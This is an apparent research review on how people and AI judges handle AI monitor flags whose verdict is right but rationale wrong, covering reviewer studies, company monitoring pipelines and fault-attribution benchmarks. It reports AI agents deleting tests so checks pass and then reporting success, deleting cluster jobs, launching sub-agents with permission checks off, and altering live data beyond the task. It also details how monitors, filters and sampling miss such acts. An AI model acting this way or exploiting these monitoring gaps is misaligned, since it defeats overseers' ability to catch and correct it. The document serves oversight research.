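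Reviewers who can judge the case themselves may also benefit less. On problems that participants said they could answer immediately, they judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0 percent of the time when they saw it alone and 61.5 percent when they saw both arguments. Few judgements fell into this category, so the difference may not be reliable, but it is a reason to test the format on programmers before adopting it.

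### What people look for in an explanation

*AI, Take the Wheel* examined which features of an explanation attract people and which are associated with correct answers. The researchers organised a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then decided what to submit.

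The researchers scored each explanation on 57 features and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. The coherence of the reasoning, as rated by a language model, predicted whether the AI was right with 72 percent accuracy. The presence of quotations predicted the team's choice with 70 percent accuracy. Neither feature was among the six best predictors of the other outcome. The only feature among the six best predictors of both outcomes was how firmly the explanation rested on evidence from the question.

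This study was observational. The researchers didn't vary whether explanations included quotations, so teams may have liked the explanations with quotations for other reasons. The researchers also didn't pair right answers with deliberately wrong reasons.

Explanations also seem to have played only a small part in the teams' discussions. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. Agreement with or between the AI agents accounted for 54.8 percent of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0 percent and explanations for 4.4 percent. Players may not have mentioned everything that influenced them, but these figures suggest that a monitor's rationale could matter less when reviewers have another cue, such as a second monitor's verdict.

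That cue can mislead them. In the used-car study, some participants saw separate AI assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details. The researchers chose listings so that the AI's overall advice was equally accurate whether or not these assessments agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed correct advice more often (80.0 percent, up from 70.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0 percent, down from 37.5). Both assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed. Two monitors built on the same model could likewise agree on a flag for the same mistaken reason.

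### Reported trust and actual reliance

Reported trust is how a person rates an AI system on a questionnaire, and reliance is what the person does with its advice. Participants in the study of moral judgements didn't have to act on a verdict, so even their agreement scores are ratings and don't measure reliance.

People's trust in a model and their reliance on it do not always change together. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people tried an interface that annotated an AI model's answers about scholarly papers with claims and supporting evidence. They reported less trust in the model than when they used a plain interface (p = 0.015), but their reliance on it did not clearly change (p = 0.31). The researchers suggest that the annotations made people doubt the model while the interface's openness reassured them. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.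 In the architecture study, by contrast, behaviour changed but trust ratings hardly did.

Ratings of helpfulness are similarly limited as a measure of how well people judge answers. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants called the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0 percent of cases and the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5 percent, yet those who saw the full reasoning judged answers slightly more accurately.

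Within a single format, however, people accepted the AI's answer much more often when they found the reasoning helpful. For the full reasoning, the acceptance rate was 86.7 percent when they found it helpful and 35.6 percent when they didn't. Poor reasoning may have led them to reject the answer, or they may have already doubted the answer and blamed the reasoning. If even part of the gap comes from the reasoning, bad rationales could lead reviewers to reject many of a monitor's correct flags.

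### Trust after repeated wrong reasons

A reviewer sees many rationales from the same monitor, whereas Park and colleagues showed each participant only one. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tracked the trust of more than 200 people over a series of tasks in which some explanations argued persuasively for wrong answers. Trust in each task depended mainly on that task's explanation, with little carried over from earlier tasks. Trust gradually fell when people repeatedly caught misleading explanations, and it recovered after a run of honest ones.

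On this evidence, a few bad rationales might not reduce trust in a monitor for long. But the misleading explanations in the experiment came with wrong answers, so Fan and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two. Wrong answers alone can have longer-lasting effects. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confident but incorrect predictions reduced trust over many later interactions. When the errors affected only one type of input, people lost trust in the AI for that type. Reviewers might similarly learn to doubt a monitor's rationales about deleted files but still believe its rationales about data leaks.

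*Adjust for Trust* proposes showing people arguments for the AI's advice when their trust is low, in the hope that they will reject good advice less often. This could backfire with a monitor whose verdicts are better than its reasons, because its arguments may be why reviewers distrust it.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) came closer to isolating the effect of repeated wrong reasons. Their user study included a five-round session in which a model's later predictions were correct but its explanations stayed wrong. They conclude that explanations can affect trust in a model. However, the explanations were highlighted pixels rather than text, and a reviewer would see far more than five flags in a week. None of these studies follows people through a long series of correct verdicts with wrong written reasons.

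Teso and Kersting's method also lets people respond when a prediction is right but its explanation is wrong. The user accepts the prediction and marks the irrelevant parts of the explanation. The method turns those marks into new training examples that teach the model not to depend on those parts. A reviewer of the checkout transcript could do something similar by confirming the flag and crossing out step 22.

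## How people review the work of AI agents

A reviewer who rules out step 22 still has to find the real problem at step 31. Two studies from 2026 suggest how often reviewers would find it. In both, people checked an AI agent's work without a monitor's help, roughly as a reviewer must after rejecting the monitor's reason. Unlike the participants, though, that reviewer has the flag as a warning that something may be wrong.

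### Mistakes in a list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in the studies, Magentic-UI, does tasks in a web browser. It displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots, so its users review something much like a transcript.

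In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in to correct the agent. The tasks were to add a pizza to an online order, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A reviewer of the checkout transcript could just as easily believe the agent's final report at step 40.

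Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. In the second study, 12 people used these summaries to judge finished answers, with the full list of steps still available.

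| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly (%) | Right answers judged correctly (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 | 92 | 391 |
| Citation | 52 | 83 | 390 |
| Specification | 65 | 100 | 525 |

Each format had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences between formats. Participants' comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and some cited the mere presence of evidence. One participant complained that citations force the reader to follow the agent's path. A monitor's rationale could similarly keep a reviewer's attention near step 22.

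Another participant said an early error showed that everything after it was unreliable. That is often sensible when checking an agent's answer, because later steps build on earlier ones. But a false rationale doesn't discredit a monitor's flag in the same way.

### A clearer display with the same missed errors

The third study tested a new interface built around the specification. The interface linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots, and marked it with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

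People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements were about right answers, and the new interface did not help people catch more errors.

When people caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but this difference is also uncertain because there were so few judgements. When they missed one, they were more confident in their judgement, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64.

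Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers had added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. A requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick, along with links to supposed evidence.

A false tick and a false rationale both direct the reader to evidence for an untrue claim. The tick supports a wrong verdict, however, while the rationale for the checkout flag supports a correct one. Extra confidence would therefore help a reviewer confirm that flag, but the study gives no reason to think the reviewer would find the deleted test.

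### Checking the wrong thing

Programming is closer to the checkout example. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

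Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers used the interaction records to work out how far each person got in checking the work.

| Furthest point reached | Cases | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 | 0 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | 0 |
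| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 | 0 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | 0 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | 0 |
| Recognised and fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 | 26 |
| Found and fixed the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 | 2 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's approved charges, subtract refunds and handle cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge was reasonable but could not reveal this fault, while testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total should have been zero.

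The five people who tested for an unrelated problem are the closest match to a reviewer whose monitor points to the wrong place. None of them went on to fix the real defect. Five cases are too few to estimate how often reviewers would recover after being misdirected, and these people had chosen the wrong problem themselves. A reviewer who opens step 22 because a monitor recommended it may be quicker than they were to look elsewhere.

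A correct rationale would probably have helped most in the 23 cases of general checking, where people were willing to check but did not know what to look for. It might have helped the five people who had the evidence on their screens and misread it less. Participants readily identified the problem in the visible defects, where a comment explained the fault. Those defects resemble a correct flag with a correct rationale, while the silent defects resemble having no flag. The study did not test a correct flag with a wrong rationale, which falls somewhere between the two.

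Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not clearly related to success. A company choosing reviewers should therefore probably look for people who can do the agent's job, though even they may miss many faults.

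People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but long pauses in typing were also more common when people succeeded, which suggests that they stopped to read and think. A reviewer with many flags to check may not have an extra five minutes for each one.

People may also look harder after a recent failure, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If alertness fades this quickly, a reviewer who has just read several harmless transcripts may not search far beyond step 22.

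Feedback may help reviewers fix silent defects. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, though practice could explain part of the improvement. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Their confidence barely changed, so reviewers' confidence would be a poor guide to whether training had worked.

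### How developers check agents at work

Participants in an experiment have time set aside for checking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents at work. Twelve worked at the same large technology company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into writing instructions and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and they reviewed the result afterwards. Some reviewed it thoroughly, and one read and approved every line. But the researchers also identified four common shortcuts:

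- Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the output, the agent's stated reasons or its summary of changes.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The first three shortcuts would miss the misbehaviour in the checkout transcript. The plan to correct the rounding function is sensible, the remaining tests pass, and the final report describes a successful repair. A reviewer who found step 22 harmless and then made these quick checks would have three more reasons to dismiss the flag. The tests would be especially misleading, since they pass only because of the misbehaviour.

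Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are necessary adaptations and that nobody can examine everything an agent does. Developers said that code they hadn't written was hard to follow, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Someone reviewing a colleague's flagged transcript has neither written the code nor set the task, so they may depend more on the monitor's account of what went wrong.

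### From transcript to human decision

AI companies that monitor their own agents have to decide which transcripts a person will see. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a process with several stages, which starts with two monitors reading samples of the work that its models do for employees. One monitor reads only the agent's responses, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompts, which contain the earlier part of the task, and it receives anything the first monitor flags.

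*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, gives the sampling rates from Anthropic's next report. A "scaffold" here is the software that lets a model act as an agent.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds | Response only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
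| Consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All remaining traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02% |

A low sampling rate matters less for a long transcript, because each new prompt gives the monitor another chance to see what happened earlier. Suppose the second monitor samples each step of the checkout transcript independently and can read all the previous steps. It then has ten chances to see the deletion, from step 31 to step 40. It would see the deletion in about 94 percent of such transcripts at a sampling rate of 25 percent, and in about 2 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent.

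The flags next pass through a filter. Anthropic reported in April that the second monitor flagged about 1 percent of the internal traffic it read, and the filter removed 95 percent of those flags. That leaves about five flags per 10,000 exchanges. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying actions, and researchers review about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work) each week. For flags from the second monitor, a researcher sees around 30 transcript summaries a week.

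The filter can discard real cases. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but the filter discarded both flags. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. If a filter relies on the monitor's description, a wrong rationale could also cause it to discard a real case. For example, a flag that described the deleted test as routine tidying might never reach a human reviewer.

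The summary can also give the reviewer a wrong reason when the monitor gave a right one. The monitor might correctly identify step 31, but the summarising tool might leave it out or emphasise step 22. To measure what reviewers receive, a company would have to check the summary as well as the monitor's original output.

Researchers report the cases that concern them, and staff discuss these on Anthropic's internal Slack and decide how much effort to spend investigating. They might then undo the damage, search for similar actions, block a repeat or change how the company trains its models. Most of these responses depend on knowing what the agent did. If a monitor reports that an agent deleted temporary folders when it actually deleted tests, a search for similar cases would not find other deleted tests. Anthropic says it has not evaluated how well these investigations catch misaligned behaviour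 or lead to effective fixes.

Some agents are outside this process. ai.rud.is describes an incident from the August report in which an employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted many jobs on a cluster, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

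Human attention is even scarcer when a company searches its old records. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs, such as web addresses, that models had reached the internet. Its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had picked out. At 50 a week, people would need more than 3,000 years to read that many. In a search this large, another model usually reads the flags, and the experiments on human reviewers provide little evidence of how a model would respond to a wrong reason.

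OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents. In March 2026 the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models, and it covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. The monitor could read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

### What the published figures leave out

Companies test these systems with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they have written or generated to contain harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports that its current second monitor flagged 100 percent of one set of these transcripts. But GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge a whole monitoring system from figures like this, because a later filter may discard a transcript the monitor flagged. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees independently flagged. GovAI replies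 that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Anthropic ran one small test that partly answers the criticism. It added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day of ordinary traffic, and four of them got through the second stage. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. Anthropic didn't run a similar test for flags from the monitor that reads only responses. It also regularly changes its filters without measuring how many real cases the new versions miss.

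GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the fraction of agents' output that they monitor, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a model might attempt, since the results mean little otherwise.

The first three figures combine in a simple way. Let m be the share of attacks in monitored traffic, d the share of those that the monitor flags, s the share of flags that survive the filter, and e the share that reviewers escalate. The share of all attacks that reviewers escalate is then

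m × d × s × e.

Suppose m and d are both 0.9, and s is 0.8, as in Anthropic's small test. If two-thirds of the flags have right reasons, and reviewers escalate 95 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest, e is about 0.87. Reviewers would then escalate 56 of every 100 attacks, even though the monitor flags 90 percent of those it sees. If every reason were right, they would escalate about 62. In this invented example, wrong reasons account for five or six missed attacks and the filter accounts for about 14, so a company might do better to fix the filter first.

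None of GovAI's recommendations concerns the monitor's rationales, so a company could publish every recommended figure without revealing how often its monitors identify the real fault. Anthropic's April report gives flag rates and describes the monitors' reasoning as "reasonably faithful", but it doesn't report how often their rationales are correct.

Synthetic attacks would make that rate fairly easy to measure, because whoever creates the attack knows where the harmful step is. The company could compare each rationale with the planted fault and report escalations separately for right and wrong reasons, which would give real values of r and w for its own reviewers. These values would not show how much of the gap between r and w the wrong reasons had caused, because monitors may give wrong reasons most often for cases that people also find difficult.

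### Changing only the rationale

To isolate the effect of a wrong reason, researchers would have to show different reviewers the same correctly flagged transcript and change only the monitor's rationale. The studies of web and coding agents did not do this. The experiments with birds, buildings and X-rays came closer, but their participants could see all the evidence at once.

A direct experiment could use transcripts like the checkout example. Researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to see the flag with a rationale citing step 31, with a rationale citing step 22, or with no rationale. They would record whether the reviewer confirmed the flag, and ask which step contained the misbehaviour and what the agent had done.

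Including a version with no rationale would help show whether a false reason is worse than none. If reviewers found step 31 more often with no rationale than with the rationale about step 22, it would be better for the monitor to give no reason when its confidence is low. Recording which steps reviewers opened, and for how long, would help explain any difference.

A small experiment of this kind could detect a large effect. If reviewers confirm 95 percent of flags with right reasons and 70 percent of flags with wrong ones, about 35 independent judgements of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they confirm 85 percent of flags with wrong reasons, it would take about 140 of each. A real experiment would need more, because judgements by the same person or about the same transcript are not independent.

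The experiment would need harmless transcripts as well as harmful ones, ideally in the proportion that reviewers see at work. If every flag were correct, reviewers could learn to confirm everything, and the rationale would hardly matter. The harmless transcripts would need to be flagged with the kinds of reasons that monitors give for actual false alarms. All the transcripts would also need to be long enough that reading them in full takes substantial effort.

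## Tests of whether models find the fault they detect

The harm from wrong rationales depends partly on how often monitors produce them. The earlier comparison used an invented rate, in which a third of monitor A's correct flags had wrong reasons. Several benchmarks (sets of test cases with known answers) now allow a rough estimate of the real rate. When AI models correctly noticed that a mathematical solution contained a bad step, they named the wrong step 28 to 37 percent of the time. In a 2026 test on real transcripts of coding agents, the best models failed to cite the relevant passage in almost half of the cases, even though they were told that there was something to find.

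### What monitor benchmarks score

Benchmarks built for monitors mostly test detection. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples of answers, code and reasoning. Half of the samples contain misbehaviour, which means breaking a safety rule, giving in to a biased hint or exploiting a loophole in the task. Each of these samples is paired with a harmless response to the same request.

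Yang and colleagues report a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each monitor. Miss rates ranged from under 10 percent to about 70 percent, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (r = −0.54). Yang and colleagues state that they tested whether monitors detect misbehaviour, not whether they can locate it or identify what triggered it.

In one version of the test, monitors had to quote evidence whenever they reported misbehaviour. The benchmark did not score the quotations, but asking for them changed the verdicts. Monitors missed fewer violations of safety rules but raised far more false alarms about them. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors read too much into text that is easy to quote. Asking for evidence helped little with biased reasoning, where the fault is often spread over the whole answer. Requiring citations, as Dubois and colleagues advised, may still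 protect against invented events, but it may also lead monitors to flag harmless text because they need something to quote.

*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives models a task closer to a real monitor's work. Apollo Research inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into transcripts of real coding sessions. Sixteen models then rated 2,904 of these transcripts for severity from 1 to 10. Each model was told which type of failure to look for, but not what had been inserted or where. Ratings from the best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 means an identical ranking. The reference scores came from a more elaborate process that also used AI models, so they are not an independent standard.

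The models had to justify their scores in detail, but the published results measure only the scores. In one of Apollo Research's examples, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, making changes to live data that were hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation but rated it 2, while the reference score was 8. If an operator sent reviewers only the cases scored above 5, they would not see this correct rationale.

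In a case of the reverse, an agent saved a website token, a short code that identifies a site, in a configuration file. Tokens of this type are public by design, and the reference score was 2. GPT-5.4 Nano found the right action but described it as a serious leak and rated it 8. The length of the rationales was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the scores. As with synthetic attacks, Apollo Research could have checked the rationales against the failures it had inserted.

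### A bad step in a solution with the right answer

Most benchmarks that test both detection and attribution come from research on AI judges, which are models that grade text written by other models. A judge's task resembles a monitor's, but a judge usually grades a mathematical solution, a conversation or an article, and the faults in it are mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. The results suggest what monitors might get wrong, but they do not measure any monitor in use.

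In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) made the most direct comparison. They took 450 solutions to math problems, with a median of 13 steps, in which human graders had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". All the other steps stayed the same, including the last, so the answer was still correct and a judge could not find the fault by checking it.

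Three judges read each altered solution and either named the first bad step or reported none. They also read the original solutions, which showed how often they raised false alarms.

| Judge | Altered solutions flagged (%) | Exact step named (%) | Share of correct flags with the right step (%) | Original solutions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 65 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 63 | 49.3 |
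| o4-mini | 94.2 | 68.0 | 72 | 40.4 |

Models flagged a solution 26 to 33 percentage points more often than they named the right step. The fourth column, calculated from the second and third, corresponds to the share a in the earlier model of confirmed cases. Its values happen to be close to the two-thirds assumed for monitor A.

Some of the wrong answers were close. Between 76 and 81 percent of correct flags named a step within two of the altered one, so a patient reviewer would often have found the fault. About a fifth named a step further away, which is far off in a 13-step solution.

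In a separate task, the judges saw only one step and the steps before it, and decided whether that step followed. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, 94.7 percent, but it also rejected 29.6 percent of the sound ones, and it came last at naming the exact faulty step in a full solution. A company that chose its monitor by detection rate alone could therefore end up with the one that is worst at locating faults.

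Mittal and Arike also deleted steps to test whether judges noticed incomplete reasoning. With 70 percent of the middle steps gone, the judges still rated completeness about 3 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.2 for the reference scores, which GPT-4.1 had produced with access to the full solution. In the experiment with moral judgements, people also overlooked omissions more than other flaws, so a second AI model might not help much in catching rationales that leave out the decisive step.

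### Choosing the worse conversation and saying why

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the reason part of the score in *RankJudge*, where judges compare two conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document. One of the conversations has a flaw in a single turn. The judge has to choose the better conversation, name the flawed turn in the other and pick the type of flaw from a list of seven, such as contradicting an earlier statement or refusing a question that the document answers. It earns credit only if all three answers are right. Tang and colleagues argue that scoring the verdict alone would not distinguish picking the right conversation from understanding why it is better.

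They rated 21 judges on a scale like the one used for chess players, on which each pair of conversations also has a rating for difficulty. If a judge's rating is J and a pair's rating is Q, the chance of getting all three answers right is

1 / (1 + 10^((Q − J) / 400)).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1959, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest, 762. Failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant was among the hardest flaws, with a median rating of 1525. By the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would get all three answers right on a typical pair of this kind 92 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 (rated 1510) 48 percent and gpt-oss-20b 1 percent. Unneeded refusals were much easier, at 849, and the corresponding figures are over 99 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 38 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

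The ratings cover all three answers together, so they don't give the gap between detection and attribution in percentage points. But random guessing would pick the better conversation half the time. If gpt-oss-20b does at least that well on the ambiguous questions, then when it picks the better conversation, it nearly always gets the turn or the type of flaw wrong.

The weaker judges blamed "evasion", meaning that the assistant had avoided the question, far more often than it occurred. For the weakest judge, the excess was 41.6 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were at most 2 points for every type of fault. Evasion fits almost any unsatisfactory answer, much as "suspicious file operations" would fit many transcripts. A monitor that often gives the same general reason may be detecting that something is wrong without identifying what.

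Some of the hardest pairs may have had faulty labels. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrong, concentrated among the most difficult. They removed those 17 and the hardest 5 percent of the rest before publishing the ratings.

### False statements and flawed papers

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) tested detection, location and correction separately, using 1,001 answers from a science forum on Reddit. A language model introduced a false statement into each answer by reversing a claim or swapping one term for another, such as "RNA" for "DNA". Human annotators checked the results. The tested models then judged whether an answer contained an error, marked where it was and, for swapped terms, restored the original.

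| Model | Judged correctly whether there was an error (%) | Located a reversed claim (%) | Located a swapped term (%) | Restored the original term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 | 66 | 47 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71 | 61 | 46 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67 | 69 | 13 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 59 | 7 | 21 |

The columns are not directly comparable. Guessing would get about half of the judgements right but would rarely locate the error, and every answer in the location task contained one. In the last column, the models could see exactly which term was wrong, but GPT-4o restored the original only 28 percent of the time, under scoring that gave no credit for a different wording. A monitor could similarly identify step 31 but fail to explain what the agent did there.

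Wang and colleagues sorted 5,826 wrong answers from the task of locating a swapped term and judged 61 percent of them unrelated to the actual error. The models tended to pick prominent scientific terms or general phrases, which Wang and colleagues call "salient distractors". The deletion at step 22 of the checkout transcript would be a good distractor, because deleting files looks suspicious whatever the files are.

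*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used much longer texts. AI models inserted errors that each undermined one of the main claims of a machine-learning paper, producing 713 flawed versions. Five models then read these versions and each listed up to ten suspect passages per paper, starting with the most serious.

| Model | Error in first passage (%) | Error in first three (%) | Error in first ten (%) |
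|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 |

Every paper contained an error, so a model that called every paper flawed would have been right all 713 times. If GPT-5 had done this, its first choice of passage would have been the wrong reason for a correct verdict 91 percent of the time.

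That figure is probably much higher than it would be for ordinary errors, because Xi and colleagues had the models that inserted the errors try to find them again and discarded any that the models found. A paper could also contain a genuine mistake that a model rightly ranked above the planted one. The benefit of giving several candidates does carry over to monitoring. GPT-5 found the error more than four times as often when it gave ten passages as when it gave one, and a reviewer can check ten cited steps faster than a whole transcript.

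### Decisions in coding agents' transcripts

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can find the passage that matters in a real coding agent's transcript. They collected 100 sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up, and hid the objection and everything after it. The monitor then had to identify the decision that the user most needed to check and cite one or two passages as evidence.

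For each session, the researchers prepared a description of the decision and the smallest set of passages that would prove it. A language model drafted these annotations, and human reviewers corrected them and agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions. Some of the decisions were reasonable choices that the agent should have mentioned, not misbehaviour. A monitor could also get no credit for pointing to another decision that deserved attention, because the user had objected to something else.

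Eight models read the raw transcripts and cited at least one of the right passages in 34 to 55 percent of sessions, although the instructions stated that every session contained such a decision. In a separate test, three of the models classified sessions by whether they contained anything the user should know about. Half of the 100 sessions did.

| Model | Flagged sessions with something to report (%) | Flagged sessions with nothing to report (%) | Cited a right passage in the main test (%) |
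|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 | 88 | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46 | 36 | 51 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has a high detection rate because it flagged nearly every session, as the next column shows, so a correct flag from it is hardly evidence that it found the decision in question. The other two models flagged about half of the sessions they should have flagged, and with only 50 sessions of each kind, their lead over guessing could be due to chance. The last column comes from a larger set of sessions and different instructions, so subtracting it from the first would not give a reliable gap.

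Sun and colleagues also planted five changes in each of 100 software projects. The changes contradicted the project's documentation but passed its existing tests. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84 percent of the altered projects in a sample of 50 and 52 percent of unaltered ones, but it scored only 0.33 out of 1 for identifying where in the code the changes were. Noticing any one of the five changes would justify a flag, but a perfect location score required finding all five.

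In the same test, the better models were more successful at explaining what had changed than at locating the change. Kimi K3 scored 0.69 for explanation and 0.51 for location, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.60 and 0.43. DeepSeek's two models did slightly better at location than at explanation, but poorly at both. Two AI judges graded these answers and often disagreed about location, where one gave GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54 and the other gave it 0.32.

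If monitor A cited the wrong passage half the time, as real monitors may, 45 of its 90 correct flags would have wrong reasons instead of 30. For monitor A to match monitor B's 80 well-explained flags, reviewers would then have to confirm the wrong-reason flags at least 78 percent as often as the others, up from 67 percent. The estimates from the architecture study were above that level, but the one from mismatched bird photographs was below it, so monitor A might lose its advantage.

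### Why a model can detect a fault without finding it

One cause is loose suspicion. A monitor that flags half of all harmless transcripts will flag many harmful ones for reasons unrelated to the harm. The mathematical solutions allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Assume that false alarms are as common in altered solutions as in the originals, that they fall evenly along a solution, and that the judge names the first step it suspects. The altered step was on average about 60 percent of the way through, so about 60 percent of false alarms would come before it. Write f for the share of original solutions that the judge flagged. The judge would then blame an innocent step in

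0.6 × f

of the altered solutions.

| Judge | Predicted gap (percentage points) | Actual gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 26 |

The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out near misses and wrong answers that came after the altered step. But it suggests that excessive suspicion could account for much of the gap. Mittal and Arike found that all three judges tended to name too early a step, and they offer a similar explanation, that judges settle on the first suspicious step and stop looking. People make much the same mistake when they stop searching after finding one target.

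A judge can also reach the right verdict by comparing the result with an answer it already has. In one part of *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues added a misleading hint to a question and kept only the cases in which the model switched from the right answer to the hinted one. The misbehaviour is giving in to the hint, but a monitor that can solve the problem could flag the response because the answer is wrong, without detecting the hint.

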